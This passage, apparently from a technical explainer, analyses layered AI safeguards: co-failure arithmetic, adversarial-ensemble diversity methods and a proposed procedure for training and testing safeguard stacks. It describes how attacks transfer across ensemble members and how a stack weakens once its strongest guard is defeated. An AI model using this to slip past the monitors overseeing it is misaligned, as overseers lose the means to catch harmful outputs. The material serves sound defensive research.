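The same problem applies to safeguards. If two layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful cases, and give different verdicts on a share D of them, then

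co-failure = (p₁ + p₂ − D) / 2

More disagreement between two layers reduces co-failure only if the sum of their miss rates rises by less than the disagreement does. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful cases and miss 5.5% together, so they disagree on 9%. If a training penalty raises disagreement to 19% but also raises each miss rate to 15%, co-failure is still 5.5%. The system is also worse off if either layer stops working, because the remaining layer misses 15% of harmful cases instead of 10%.

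### Ensembles trained to have different weaknesses

Another approach is to make attacks on one member fail against the rest. Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier name the wrong object. These attacks often transfer, meaning that the same changed image fools other classifiers too.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to keep disagreement from reducing accuracy by rewarding it only among the wrong labels. For example, all members may agree that a picture shows a cat, while one gives its remaining probability to "dog" and another to "truck". An attack that pushes one member towards "dog" should then be less likely to fool the other. This doesn't work for a guard with two labels, because there is only one wrong label.

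The defence also failed against attacks designed for it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reduced this ensemble's accuracy under attack from a reported 48% to 0%. Two other ensemble defences also failed in tests designed for them.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, changed the training examples instead of rewarding disagreement. For each member of an ensemble, they made images that the member misread, then trained the other members to label those images correctly:

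loss of member i = sum over the other members j of L(fᵢ(xⱼ), y)

Here xⱼ is an image altered to mislead member j, and y is its correct label. The members started from ordinary training and then took turns training further, so the altered images reflected each member's weaknesses as they changed. Every member was still learning the correct labels, and the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to that of the other methods.

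Only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% under Pang and colleagues' method. But the ensemble's accuracy remained low when an attacker had full access and attacked all the members at once, because each member still had weaknesses and the attacker could search for changes that exploited several of them together. Alotaibi and Ahmed's distinction between attacking layers separately and attacking the assembled stack applies here too. Training each member on attacks against itself made the ensemble more robust but somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

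*TRS* (2021) keeps each member's own loss and adds a penalty for every pair:

loss = average individual loss + average pairwise penalty

The penalty is large when two members respond similarly to small changes in the input, and it also favours members whose output changes smoothly.

More recent work found a conflict between these two aims. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that making each member less sensitive to small changes made it more robust alone but also made the members more alike, so more attacks transferred. The LOTOS method reduces this transfer by training corresponding layers of the networks to respond to different directions in their input. The problem may extend to language models, since *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that alignment training can make attacks transfer more easily.

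### Why different evidence need not weaken a layer

A disagreement penalty and a new source of evidence are both meant to make the layers' errors differ. The penalty applies to every case, including those that both layers would catch, where it rewards one of them for becoming less certain. A layer with its own loss and its own evidence is trained only to catch as many cases as it can, and its misses differ because different cases are hard for it.

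Abe and colleagues found something similar in a second experiment with more than a thousand ensembles. When members were equally good on average, ensembles that mixed architectures did slightly better than ensembles of one architecture, so diversity is useful when it doesn't make the members worse. But choosing stronger members helped much more, even though their predictions were more alike.

That finding concerns an average's accuracy on images that nobody had altered to attack it, and the balance can shift for safeguards. Suppose two layers each miss 20% of harmful cases. Lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces co-failure from 9.8% to 8.2%, about a sixth. If each misses only 1%, the same change reduces co-failure from 0.37% to 0.27%, more than a quarter, and correlation accounts for nearly all the remaining joint misses. The more accurate the layers are, the larger the share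 of co-failures a developer can remove by making their errors different. A weak layer with unusual errors is still a poor choice, as Yang's short blocklist showed.

### A training procedure

The findings suggest a procedure for training a stack. Researchers have tested most of its parts, but usually in other systems, and nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure.

| Step | What researchers have tested | What is inferred |
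|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose layers that read different evidence and are each reasonably accurate | Yang and Cunningham and colleagues measured such layers in existing stacks | That the evidence, and not some other difference, caused the gain |
| 2. Train each layer on its own loss, without another layer's score as an input | Ensembles and models with several inputs | That safeguard layers behave the same way |
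| 3. Add cases that the other layers miss, and harmless cases in the same style | Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the selection on images, and Karne tested the matched styles on guards | That the two work together for guards |
| 4. Set all thresholds together, within one false-positive budget | Karne tested vetoes and averages of monitors within a fixed budget | That a wider search over thresholds would do better |
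| 5. Test the stack with each layer switched off | Webb and colleagues and Jeffares and colleagues did this with ensembles | That the results are a good guide to retraining |
| 6. Attack the whole stack and return to step 3 | Alotaibi and Ahmed tested direct attacks | That repeating the cycle keeps reducing co-failure |

For step 3, the loss on harmful cases for one layer could be

(1 − w) × average loss on all harmful cases + w × average loss on those the other layers miss

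If the other layers miss 10% of the training cases, w = 0 gives these cases 10% of the total weight, and w = 0.5 gives them 55%. With w = 1, the layer would train only on what the others miss and might never learn to replace them, which is the weakness of the joint veto loss. No experiment on safeguards shows which value of w is best. The other layers' verdicts should only select the cases, and the labels have to come from another source, or the layer will learn the other layers' mistakes.

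Sometimes a layer can't learn the added cases because its input contains too few signs of harm, as with Anthropic's old output guard. Such a layer needs to read more of the exchange, since giving those cases more weight would mainly cause false alarms.

Step 5 can reveal a weakness that doesn't show in the full stack's miss rate. Suppose a stack made up of a guard, a probe and the model's own refusals misses 1% of harmful cases. It misses 1.2% without the probe, 3% without the refusals and 30% without the guard, so an attacker who defeats the guard faces a much weaker stack. The probe and the model need more training on cases that only the guard catches. Adding the stack's current misses to the training data would not fix the weakness, because they don't include those cases.

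The developer can calculate these results from verdicts recorded once, except for layers that change what the model receives, which require new runs.

These tests need labelled cases, which developers seldom have for live traffic. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that needs no labels. They give two models a pair of statements, exactly one of which is true. If both models accept both statements, they have made the same mistake, even if nobody knows which statement is false. For language-model judges, the pair could be "this request is harmful" and "this request is harmless", though nobody appears to have tried this with safeguards. In the original experiments, the check revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the dataset, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The check can't find cases where both judges consistently call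 a harmful request harmless, so a low count doesn't show that co-failure is rare.

Step 6 is necessary because layers can resist attacks designed against one another and still all fail against a single attack aimed at all of them, as the image ensembles did. Successful attacks make good training cases for the next round, but they are no longer a fair test once the layers have trained on them. The developer therefore has to set some aside before retraining, preferably whole types of attack.
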